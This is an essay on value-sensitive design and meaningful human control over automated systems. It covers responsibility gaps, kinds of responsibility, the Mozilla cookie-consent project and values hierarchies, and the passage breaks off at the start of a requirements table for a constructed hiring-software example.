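# Value-sensitive design and human control: can responsibility be built into socio-technical systems?

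## Control, responsibility and design: the terms of the question

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is an approach to making technology that takes account of human values throughout the design process. Batya Friedman and her colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, in the field of human–computer interaction. Their page *About VSD* defines a value as whatever is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. One branch of the approach deals with human control over automated systems. Its supporters want engineers to treat control as they already treat safety or reliability, as a quality to specify, build in and test. They hope that when such a system does harm, someone will properly bear responsibility for it.

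An invented case in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) shows why anyone would need to design for human control. An employer writes interview questions, and applicants record their answers on video. Software rates each recording by correlating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice with traits such as creativity, willingness to learn and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on video interviews with the employer's current staff and on those employees' annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists the applicants who go on to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer get any explanation of how the software produces them. The employer's motives are respectable enough: it saves money on screening staff, it wants a more diverse workforce, and it expects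 software to discriminate less than people do.

Suppose the system unjustly rejects a well-qualified applicant. Perhaps most of the current staff grew up in the same region, and the software has come to treat their accent as a sign of conscientiousness. Who answers for the rejection? The employer did not know that accent affected the results. The developers did not choose the staff, write the evaluations or set the pass mark. The managers who wrote the evaluations did not know they were producing training data. Each can truthfully say this in their own defence, but the applicant still has no job. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act counts hiring among its high-risk uses of AI and requires human oversight there.

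### The system and the people around it

The applicant's rejection came from the software's score combined with a pass mark, a set of old evaluations and an office routine in which nobody watches the recordings that fall below the mark. Engineers and philosophers call this combination a socio-technical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and surroundings through which it works. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines teams of people and machine swarms in crisis management, lists roles, procedures, training and infrastructure among the factors that distribute responsibility in such a system. All of these can be designed, as well as the software. The employer could, for example, have a recruiter watch every twentieth rejected interview without changing the code.

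When several people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what, a difficulty philosophers call the "problem of many hands". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was poor, the interface was bad, the makers had too much confidence in their code, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person, because any one of these failings might not have killed anyone without the others. Systems that learn from data, which the Therac-25 did not, make the problem worse because they can behave in ways that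 even their makers may be unable to explain.

Designers in this tradition begin by asking whom a system affects. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, separates direct stakeholders, who use a technology or otherwise interact with it, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected without interacting with it. ("Design for values" is an umbrella term, common at Delft University of Technology, for VSD and related approaches.) In the hiring system, the recruiter and the applicant, who talks to its camera, are both direct stakeholders. Indirect stakeholders include the applicant's family and the team that will work with whoever gets the job. The applicant's position shows that interacting with a system does not guarantee influence over it. The parties also want different things. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention the employer's interest in less discrimination and a larger pool of applicants,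 and the applicant's interest in having a say over how they present themselves.

Such concerns have to become requirements to affect what engineers build. A functional requirement states what a system must do, such as score each recording or list everyone above the pass mark. A non-functional requirement states a quality the system must have in doing it. *Non-Functional Requirements (glossary)* (2025), in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives availability, reliability, maintainability, safety and security as typical examples. Controllability would also belong on that list. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes it as people's capacity to direct a system, oversee it, intervene in it and override it when necessary. The hiring software meets every functional requirement its buyer set, but it gives people no way to notice an unjust score in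 time to undo it.

### Two senses of control

The employer has plenty of causal control, in the sense that it can change what happens. It can raise the pass mark so that fewer people get through, or switch the software off so that nobody gets a score.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that causal control is not enough to make a person morally responsible for what a system does. Writing mainly about weapons, they give the example of an operator who only has to press a button, by reflex, when a light goes on. The operator is "in the loop" and pressing the button affects what happens, but the operator has neither the information nor the options to decide anything. Even someone who contributes a great deal, and on purpose, may still not be morally responsible, because she may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances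 or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share at least three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, must be able to know and consider the likely consequences, and must be free to act otherwise. So the control that responsibility requires includes knowledge, the capacity to use it, and an opportunity to act on it.

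The employer lacks the knowledge this test requires, since it has no idea what the scores measure. But ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have known better. This employer bought a product that explains nothing and, as far as the story goes, never asked for one that did, which weakens its excuse. A designer who adds or leaves out explanations changes what the employer can reasonably be expected to know, and therefore what excuses it has later.

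People can lack capacity and opportunity even when knowledge is available. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues imagine a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. She has complete formal authority but does not assess any candidates herself. If the scores reached her only after the selection was over, she would lack the opportunity as well. They draw on human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together, to argue that nobody should carry more responsibility than their authority allows, or hold more authority than they have the ability to use. Organisations break this rule often enough that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. A design that puts a tired recruiter in front of an "approve"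 button might create a moral crumple zone while appearing from the outside to keep a human in control.

### Kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and much confusion in this field arises when people answer one version of it with an argument about another.

| Kind | What it is | An example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking responsibility | A duty to see to it that something goes well | The head of recruitment must check that the scores do not shut out qualified people |
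| Blame | Deserving censure for a wrong, given what one intended, knew or controlled | A sales manager saw test results that showed bias and sold the software anyway |
| Accountability | Owing an account to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences | The employer must explain its rejection figures to an equality regulator |
| Legal liability | Owing compensation or a penalty under the law | A court orders the employer to pay the applicant damages |
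| Answerability | Being open to a justified demand for reasons, at fault or not | The applicant asks why she failed, and the head of recruitment owes her a real reply |

Liability often requires no blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability, under which a party pays regardless of fault, requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore make the employer compensate the applicant even if nobody there had done anything wrong. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, warns against settling for liability, because once someone has been found to pay after the event, the others no longer have to answer for it. Accountability in her sense stays with everyone connected to the outcome, which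 gives all of them a reason to take care beforehand.

Answerability is the least familiar item in the table, and much of what follows depends on it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain it with the example of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many actions without a person approving each one. The agent manages the correspondence of a research-group leader, and over some weeks it declines so many meetings that one of her students loses touch with her. She did not decide on each message herself, but the student is entitled to ask her about the refusals. She may offer a justification, that the refusals were correct given what else was urgent. She may instead offer an excuse, that her instructions to the agent were flawed but she could not reasonably have known it. Blame becomes possible only if she has neither. Baum and colleagues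 hold that she owes the student a reply even if her instructions were faultless, because she had the chance to take precautions before the agent started work. Not every philosopher accepts such a strict form of answerability.

The terminology is not settled. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call the duty to explain one's reasons to others "moral accountability", which is close to what Baum and colleagues mean by "answerability". It seems clearest to reserve "accountability" for arrangements in which a body has the power to demand an explanation and act on it.

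The other kinds of responsibility depend on forward-looking responsibility. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. If nobody at the company had the job of checking the scores for bias, it is hard to identify who is to blame if they are biased. The designers of a socio-technical system can assign such duties.

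### The gap, and the positions on it

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a system causes harm and no human can properly be held responsible for it. Holding someone responsible is proper only if they had enough knowledge and control to deserve it, so a gap can exist even when there is somebody to punish.

Definitions of a responsibility gap differ in detail. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) places the gap where it is indeterminate who can justifiably be held responsible, which is different from saying that nobody is. The person responsible may be hidden from the applicant behind a dozen contracts, or there may be no such person, and better record-keeping would help only in the first case. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further and argues that the concept is defective and should be split in two, separating gaps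 in knowledge from misalignments of control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count four gaps, in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and forward-looking responsibility. The last exists before any harm occurs, when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Three broad positions have formed. The first is that design can prevent the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold this view and want systems whose behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and whose results can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system does and where they stand morally. Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for AI agents. Neither proposal is about software alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who share the general outlook, criticise the belief that a new technical tool or liability rule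 would be enough, which they call "solutionism".

Others hold that design cannot build responsibility into these systems. In *The responsibility gap*, which introduced the term, Matthias (2004) argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot justly be held responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sets out a proof that accountability is impossible for certain collectives of humans and AI agents under formally stated conditions. How far the proof applies in practice depends on whether real organisations meet those conditions.

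The remaining position includes several views. In the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) separates the conditions under which gaps exist, their moral status and the possible responses to them, and one can resist the alarm about gaps at each of these points. Some philosophers deny that there is a gap, because they think plenty of people are responsible. Some accept that there are gaps but deny that they do much harm. Matthias himself describes an ordinary case of this sort, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. An unjust rejection may not be similar enough to this case, since it leaves a person with a grievance. Others think that people can fill a gap by choosing to take responsibility, as when an employer agrees in advance to answer for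 every rejection, whatever its cause.

Argument alone will not decide between these views, because each makes assumptions about what happens once a system is in use. The evidence bears on three questions. The first is whether people exercise the control they are given, since the manager may have an override and a clear explanation of every score and still sign the list without reading it. The second is whether design commitments last after the vendor retrains the model and the recruiter who checked the rejected interviews leaves and is not replaced. The third is whether a court hearing the rejected applicant's case would assign responsibility to the people the designers gave control or to someone else.

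## The case for building moral values into design

Batya Friedman was writing about responsibility before value-sensitive design had a name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1990 she discussed a programmer who had released a "computer worm", a program that copies itself, onto the internet as an experiment. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse now, but hardly anyone had come across worms then, and Friedman asked whether he had been negligent if he had not foreseen the result.

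Two years later Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn published an analysis of human agency and responsible computing. They argued that a moral agent must act on its own intentions, which computers lack, so only people can be responsible for what comes of using computers. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, a book-length account of the approach, trace the roots of its method to that paper.

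Design can still make people feel less responsible than they are. If a designer lets the machine make the decisions and gives the user only mechanical tasks, such as typing in data and carrying out the result, the user may stop feeling that the outcome is their doing. A humanlike interface makes the machine seem to have desires and intentions, so users may start to treat it as someone else who could take the blame.

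According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents in the sense that would make them responsible. Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that holding a machine responsible makes no sense because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Daniel Dennett, however, thought that a future computer might be responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would treat some artificial agents as people treat dogs, correcting them (or deleting them, if they are software) without calling them responsible. Deborah Johnson objects that this turns attention away from the people who build and use the machines. Friedman shared this concern in her early work and treated it as a problem for designers.

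### Blaming the computer

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) studied whether people mean it when they blame a computer. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian research university for 90 minutes each. They had tried to recruit as many women, but too few were enrolled. The students judged two scenarios. In one, a computer error gives a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that rates job seekers rejects a qualified worker by mistake, much as the video-interview software did.

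Each scenario came in three versions. In the first, the computer worked without human involvement. In the second, a person with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated it. In the third, someone with authority and expertise, such as the attending physician, oversaw its use.

Most of the students (79%) thought that computers make decisions, and 45% thought that computers have intentions. At least one of these beliefs was held by 83%, and both by 41%. The 83% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because every student who said that computers decide also said that they decide differently from people. One explained that the computer follows a strict algorithm. The belief in intentions is odder, because none of the students who held it could give a clear reason, even when the interviewers pressed them.

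On average 21% of the students, about six people, consistently blamed the computer itself for the error. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. So some of those who blamed the computer may have meant only that it caused the harm, as a faulty brake can cause a crash.

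The three levels of human involvement made no significant difference to whether students blamed the computer. Only about six students blamed it, so the study could hardly have detected whether having a physician in charge drew blame away from the machine. Nor can a small group of male students in 1995 be used to estimate how common the attitude is among other people. The study does show that people with technical knowledge can still blame a computer.

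Friedman and Millett therefore recommended that a system tell its users that a "who", and not a "what", is responsible for the consequences of using it. Some researchers of the time instead wanted computers to engage their users in a social relationship. A hiring program could follow Friedman and Millett's advice by naming the recruiter who answers for a rejection.

A year later, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, announced a workshop on who should control what in a computer system, and when. They define autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons and goals. Their example is a colleague they call Jim, who had welcomed video-conferencing into his office. After his first session, he noticed that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, and he could not tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He taped an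 index card to the camera as a flap for the lens and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

The equipment in Jim's office worked as its makers intended. He lacked control over it because nobody had listed a switch among its requirements. A switch would not always be enough, though, because users also lose control when a function is too complicated to find or when the system hides what it is doing.

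### The three investigations

The name "value-sensitive design" first appeared in print in a mid-1990s magazine article by Friedman. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) explains the method in detail. It consists of three kinds of investigation, which designers are supposed to repeat, using each to correct the others.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out by reasoning, without empirical study, whom the technology will affect, which values are at stake and how to trade them off. They also define each value carefully, because a word like "trust" can mislead. A computer security report of the time used it to mean the expectation that a machine will perform correctly. Friedman and her colleagues use it for a relationship between people, in which one person could be harmed by another but believes the other will not harm them. A designer who adopted the report's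 definition could build a very reliable machine and still leave its users with good reason to distrust the company behind it.

As a starting point for designers, Friedman and colleagues list twelve values that computer systems often affect, including welfare, privacy, freedom from bias, autonomy, informed consent and accountability. They define accountability as the properties that ensure that one can trace an action to a particular person, group or institution. From early on, then, the list included something close to what researchers in the human-control branch of the approach want to build.

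In an empirical investigation, researchers study how people understand a value, how they rank it against others, and whether they act as they say they do. They can use any social science method, from interviews to measurements of heart rate. In a technical investigation, designers can examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build a new one. For instance, some office video systems show colleagues a clear picture of one another and others show a blurred one, which changes the balance between privacy and knowing who is around. One designer built a notification service in which an individual's wish for privacy always overrides the group's wish to know.

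Stakeholder analysis is part of the conceptual work, but it often leads to empirical work as well. Kahn and Friedman were studying whether a large screen with a live view of a plaza could do an office worker as much good as a window. The office worker was the obvious stakeholder, but the researchers realised that the people crossing the plaza were also affected, because they were on camera without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men objected to the camera, and early results suggested that the people on the plaza worried more about the images than the viewers did.

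Designers need to defend their choice of who counts as a stakeholder. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, a catalogue of fourteen techniques, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) ask designers to give reasons for including some groups and leaving out others.

One of the fourteen techniques, "value dams and flows", deals with conflicts between stakeholders. Jessica Miller, Friedman and others introduced it in 2007 while working on a company's knowledge-sharing software. The designers list possible features and policies and ask stakeholders about each. A value dam is a feature that some people, even if only a few, strongly object to. The designers remove or change it because a small group of determined opponents can keep a system from working. A value flow is a feature that many people would welcome, and the designers try to include it. In the hiring case, a rating of accents might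 be a dam, and an explanation of each rejection might be a flow. The technique is practical, but it measures how strong and widespread people's feelings are, not whether they are justified.

### Cookies in the Mozilla browser

A project on web cookies shows how the three investigations work together. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, 59% of the websites that collected identifying information in 2000 neither told visitors they were doing so nor asked for consent. In a poll that year, 88% of users wanted websites to ask. Friedman and the computer scientist Edward Felten set out with colleagues to build informed consent into a browser.

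They began with the concept. Drawing on the ethics of medical and psychological research, they divided informed consent into five criteria:

- Disclosure: the person receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- Comprehension: the person interprets that information correctly.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the person.
- Competence: the person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities needed to consent.
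- Agreement: the person has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

They used these criteria to examine how the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved by showing users more about cookies and offering more options for refusing them. But in 1999 they still did not tell users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and Internet Explorer made users decline third-party cookies one at a time. By default, the browsers still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as they had in 1995.

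The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Each time a website set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for all others. The user could ignore the entry or click on it to learn about the cookie and manage it immediately.

Tests during this work showed that a browser could meet all five original criteria by interrupting people constantly. Users who must answer too many trivial questions become numb to them and may give a serious request no more attention than the rest. If the interruptions become annoying enough, users accept or decline everything by rote. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which requires that requests for consent not unduly divert people from what they are doing.

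The sixth criterion applies well beyond cookies. A manager who must approve two hundred hiring recommendations before lunch has many opportunities for control but may use none of them. The browser project suggests that a designer can notice such a problem early and change the requirement as well as the screen. Friedman and colleagues rightly describe the project as a proof of concept. Its evaluations helped to shape and check the design, but they did not follow ordinary users for months to see whether they made better choices about cookies.

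### Can an artefact carry a value?

Value-sensitive design assumes that designers can embed values in technology, which some philosophers deny. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* contrasts this approach with the neutrality thesis, which holds that technologies are neutral tools whose moral significance depends entirely on how people use them. The same knife can cut bread or kill someone. If the thesis is right, designers who talk of embedding values are mistaking their own good intentions for properties of the product.

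VSD's founders take a position in between, holding that an object makes some uses easier than others but does not settle how people will use it. A screwdriver is good for turning screws, will do as a pry bar, and makes a poor pillow. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes people easier to hold to account but makes privacy difficult. Alcohol locks, which stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, make drunk driving harder, but some drivers got around the early versions by keeping an air pump in the car.

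Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes gave the idea a stricter form in 2014. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if two conditions hold:

1. Its designers designed it for that value.
2. Using it serves that value.

The conditions must also be connected, so that the artefact serves the value because it was designed to. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to prevent floods and dikes keep the water out. A murderer can use a bread knife, but nobody designed it for murder, so it does not embody killing. A badly made pacemaker fails the second condition, even if its designers cared about the patient.

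This separates an embodied value from the value designers intended and the value people realise in use. The distinction helps in analysing human control. If a machine has a stop button but acts faster than any operator can react, it resembles the bad pacemaker, because its designers intended control but did not provide it. If the button works but managers discourage staff from pressing it, the machine embodies control that the organisation fails to realise, and a better button would not help.

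The account has more trouble with unintended side effects. A recommender system may steadily push its users into echo chambers although its designers wanted only to serve customers. On this account, the system does not embody the harm because nobody designed it to have that effect. That seems wrong, since the system does the same damage every day. Michael Klenk proposes looking at affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for its users, instead of the designers' intentions. The recommender's harmful tendency would then count as embodied whatever its designers intended, and an investigator would not have to work out what they were thinking. The risk is that too much would count as embodied, since even an ordinary bread knife makes stabbing possible.

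Defenders of the intention condition reply that once a harm recurs systematically, designers can no longer excuse themselves by saying they did not intend it. In their view, designers then have a duty to redesign the system for the opposite value, and if they do nothing, the system fails to embody a value it should have. So even if the product does not embody disrespect, its makers can still be blamed for failing to redesign it. This seems a reasonable way to assign blame, though Klenk's description of the product is simpler.

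For AI, the account has to cover more than objects, because on this view an AI system is a socio-technical system that also contains artificial agents and the coded norms that govern them. The rules that people follow in such a system can embody values, just as dikes can. An instruction to review every twentieth rejected interview embodies fairness if the employer adopted it for that purpose and following it would help. If the recruiters ignore it, the value is not realised. People do not embody values, because nobody designs them, but they can put values into other things. Artificial agents can embody values because they are designed, but they cannot put values into other things. They can also adapt until they no longer serve the value that their designers gave them, which is a problem for any commitment that has to last.

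The case for designing control into technology holds even if technology itself is value-neutral. A defender of neutrality can attribute all the values in Jim's office to Jim and the people who made his camera, but must still admit that the makers could have given Jim more control by fitting a switch.

### Whose values, and by what standard?

A more damaging criticism comes from those who accept that designers can build values in but question who chose them. Christopher Le Dantec and his colleagues argued in 2009 that a ready-made list favours researchers' own values. They wanted projects to begin with the experience of the people concerned. In 2012 Borning, one of the founders of value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller called for more modesty and proposed that researchers place any list of values in the context it comes from.

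In 2003 the founders of value-sensitive design started from the proposition that some values are universal, although cultures express them differently. Inuit living in an igloo, they noted, have no separate rooms but protect privacy through conventions. By 2019 Friedman and Hendry no longer gave a definite answer on universal values, as Cociancig and Heuer (2026) point out in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*.

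Noëmi Manders-Huits pointed out in 2011 that designers who simply ask stakeholders what they value will collect moral values along with preferences and whims, and that the method gives them no way to tell these apart. Everyone at a company might prefer fast hiring to careful hiring, but their agreement would not make a careless rejection fair. VSD's founders had also warned that what people want does not show what ought to be done. According to *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), Manders-Huits and, later, Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren concluded that designers should pair VSD with an explicit ethical theory.

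The lack of a standard matters most when somebody has to make a binding decision. In *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) consider governments that combine data from different agencies. A city that merges transport and environmental records can run a low-emission zone, but it may also watch some groups more closely than others. VSD can reveal this conflict. According to van de Wal and colleagues, it does not establish which value should prevail or how officials should justify the choice, and once the system is running, the choice becomes part of how the city is governed.

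Friedman and Hendry reply that moral theory is "rife with disagreement", and that a method without its own moral theory can be combined with many. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, combined VSD with care ethics to design healthcare robots. Designers also need not treat every opinion as equal. The team behind UrbanSim, a program that simulates how cities grow, openly committed itself to fairness, accountability and support for democracy, so anyone who disagreed with its choice could at least see what it was. The team kept these values separate from those that only some stakeholders held, such as a preference for business expansion or for walkable neighbourhoods.

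This reply works for projects that adopt a theory, but few do. Cociancig and Heuer examined 37 studies that applied VSD to AI and found only two that took their values from an explicit ethical theory. One of the two, by Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, used the theory of meaningful human control. Work on human control is less vulnerable to Manders-Huits's objection than most VSD work because it starts from an argument about what responsibility requires and does not have to poll stakeholders to find out. Designers still have to decide how much speed or money to give up for control, which a theory of responsibility does not settle.

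### How much of this gets built

Value-sensitive design is meant to produce technology, but few papers have used all three of its investigations to do so. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) reviewed the academic literature from 1996 to 2016 and found 219 papers that they could read. Of these, 106 used none of the three investigations, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed techniques, and 11 proposed extensions to the approach. The remaining 17, about one in thirteen, developed a technology using all three investigations.

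Even these 17 often skipped steps. Only four, including the cookie project, reported going back and forth between the investigations. Three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but the only structured method any offered for handling conflicts was value dams and flows. Most of the teams drew their technical solutions from existing products, relying largely on what they already knew.

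Of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 carried out all three investigations. These more recent figures look better than those in the earlier review, but the two reviews selected papers by different rules, so the numbers do not show a trend. The "technical investigation" in these studies was often a translation of values into design requirements, with little explanation of how the researchers did it, and some teams worked with paper or digital mock-ups. A study can therefore complete all three investigations without producing a working system.

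Only one of the 37 reported any iteration. The cookie project shows why this is a serious weakness. Its researchers discovered the need for minimal distraction only because they tested a design and then revised their idea of consent. A team that designs human oversight in a single pass probably won't find out that its overseers approve everything by rote.

Both reviews cover academic publications, so they may miss companies that use the method without writing papers about it. VSD has had influence outside universities. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) describes it as the most mature approach to human values in software engineering and says it led to a standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, for deriving ethical requirements. But practitioners have trouble applying the method. *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types* (van Grondelle,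 Smit and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to unclear boundaries between the three investigations.

Value-sensitive design seems weakest at turning values into something engineers can build. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (2025), another systematic review, lists putting values into operation among the remaining needs in software design. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* cites a review that found just two studies on turning abstract values into concrete requirements. Engineers who want to build for human control can therefore find plenty of advice on why it matters and whom to consult, but much less on what to write in the specification.

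## Human control as a non-functional requirement

In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven (2017) asks designers to treat moral values such as privacy, justice and responsibility as non-functional requirements "on a par with functional requirements". On this view, a payroll program that shows everyone's salary to the whole office is unfinished, just as it would be if it could not calculate wages.

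Designers cannot build or test "justice" directly, so they have to break it down. Engineers already do this with other abstract qualities. A telephone company that wants a reliable network sets a limit on minutes of downtime a year, then adds spare cables and backup power to meet it. Van den Hoven wants designers to break moral values down in the same way into particular features of the system, which he calls "moral specs".

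He also wants designers to start early, when they face the Collingridge dilemma. At the beginning of a project they can still change almost anything but know little about the effects. By the time they have that information, change has become difficult or expensive.

### Two Dutch failures

Van den Hoven uses two projects in the Netherlands to illustrate the problem with starting late. One was a plan to put a smart electricity meter in every home, partly to help meet the European Union's 2020 targets for carbon dioxide. The meter could record consumption every seven seconds and send the readings to the electricity company's database. With some effort, an analyst could work out from the readings which film a household had watched that evening. Privacy groups came to see the meter as a spying device, and their opposition grew over the years of development. The upper house of parliament eventually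 rejected the plan on data protection grounds.

The other project was a national system of electronic patient records. It took ten years of research, consultation and lobbying and an estimated 300 million euros. The upper house rejected this too, because of concerns about privacy and security.

In van den Hoven's view, the engineers should have listed privacy as a requirement from the start, alongside storage capacity, speed and bandwidth. By 2011 researchers had described smart meters that use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. With such meters, an electricity company could add up consumption without seeing what each household used.

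He thinks that with such attention to privacy the problems "would probably not have arisen". This is a guess, since he has no comparable project that began with privacy as a requirement and got through parliament. The cases show that neglecting a value can make a project fail after most of the money has been spent. They are less encouraging for human control in hiring. Parliament had to vote on the meter, and privacy groups had years to organise against it. An employer can choose interview software without any such vote, and rejected applicants do not know one another.

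Van den Hoven answers two objections to building values into technology. The moralism objection is that engineers should not impose morals on anyone. The relativism objection is that people's values vary so much that surveys do not find a stable set even within Europe. He replies that every technology favours some way of living, and that designers who refuse to discuss values leave the choice to commercial pressure, routine or bad intentions. This reply works better against moralism than against relativism, because it does not supply the standard that Manders-Huits found missing from value-sensitive design.

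### From a value to a requirement

Van de Poel explains how the decomposition should work by separating two tasks that designers tend to conflate. Designers conceptualise a value when they define it, largely independently of the project at hand, and specify it when they state what it requires in that project.

Van de Poel shows why the first task matters with a health app that has to protect privacy. Design teams could all sincerely aim for privacy and still build different apps, depending on what they take it to mean. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If privacy means control over one's own information, the app may collect more, but it needs a screen on which patients decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. Privacy may also mean that information flows only where it is appropriate,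 so that a diagnosis reaches the doctor but never the employer. The designers then have to settle the rules for each flow before they write the code.

Human control is just as ambiguous, since a person can be able to stop a system without understanding it well enough to be accountable for it.

Van de Poel specifies values using a diagram called a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what it takes to respect the value in a given setting, and a design requirement is what to build or do. Verdiesen summarises Van de Poel's tests for each step in a 2024 doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons. A norm has to be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement has to be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim.

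The setting can change the norms and design requirements that follow from a value. Verdiesen compares military drones flying over deserted country with the 300 drones that flew in formation at the 2017 Super Bowl. Safety is the value in both cases, but over a crowded area it may require stricter distances between drones, and therefore different rotors and proximity alerts.

The steps down the hierarchy are not logical deductions. *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) gives an example in which privacy leads to a norm of informed consent, which leads to a requirement that users actively opt in. Someone could value privacy and still reject the opt-in without contradicting themselves. Diagramming the hierarchy still helps the parties see where they disagree. They may share the value and the norm and differ only over the requirement, which is easier to discuss.

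A team can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what an existing requirement is for. This can reveal values that nobody has mentioned. Suppose one requirement for the interview software is that the pass mark must leave exactly forty applicants. This is presumably meant to save the recruiters' time, and the team can then discuss whether that is a good enough reason to reject the forty-first applicant.

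Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that "for the sake of" can describe. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing to it, or something that removes an obstacle to it. Designers who confuse these relations can easily believe they have secured a value when they have only made it possible or removed an obstacle to it.

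### Accountability in an autonomous weapon

Verdiesen's hierarchy starts from accountability for what an autonomous weapon does. She derives two norms from it: transparency of decision-making and insight into the algorithm.

For transparent decision-making, the weapon should display its decision tree and the variables it used, such as the expected collateral damage of different ways of attacking. Investigators could use these to judge whether an attack was proportionate. The weapon should also present its sensor information, including images of the site, to show that it distinguished combatants from civilians. For insight into the algorithm, the weapon needs features it would not normally have: a screen, a version of the algorithm that people can read, and a way to download the changes it has made to itself through learning. An independent body such as a war crimes tribunal could then examine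 them.

These requirements are much more definite than "the weapon shall be accountable", and an engineer could start work on most of them. Some may be impossible to meet, because a large neural network has no decision tree to display and nobody can easily read off how it decides. Every requirement in the hierarchy also concerns information, so a weapon could meet them all and still give its operator no way to call off an attack.

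Information alone also does not make anyone accountable. In the same thesis, Verdiesen describes accountability gaps at three levels. At the technical level, nobody can get the information out of the machine. At the socio-technical level, the information is available, but the operators lack the skill or motivation to interpret it. At the governance level, no institution makes them explain themselves. Her hierarchy deals mainly with the technical gap. To close the other two, a designer would have to add requirements for training and for a tribunal with the power to summon people.

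Aizenberg and van den Hoven allow for this, since they hold that requirements can be social as well as technical and can include an organisation's practices.

### A constructed example for the hiring tool

The interview software can serve to try the method out. Everything in this example, including the numbers, is invented.

The value is human control, meaning that a person understands a decision and can change it. The norm is that nobody is rejected unless a recruiter has understood the case and can reverse the result. Four requirements might follow, one of which involves planted errors. The employer marks strong applications for rejection and mixes them in with the real ones to see whether recruiters notice.

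| Requirement | How to test it | How it serves the norm |
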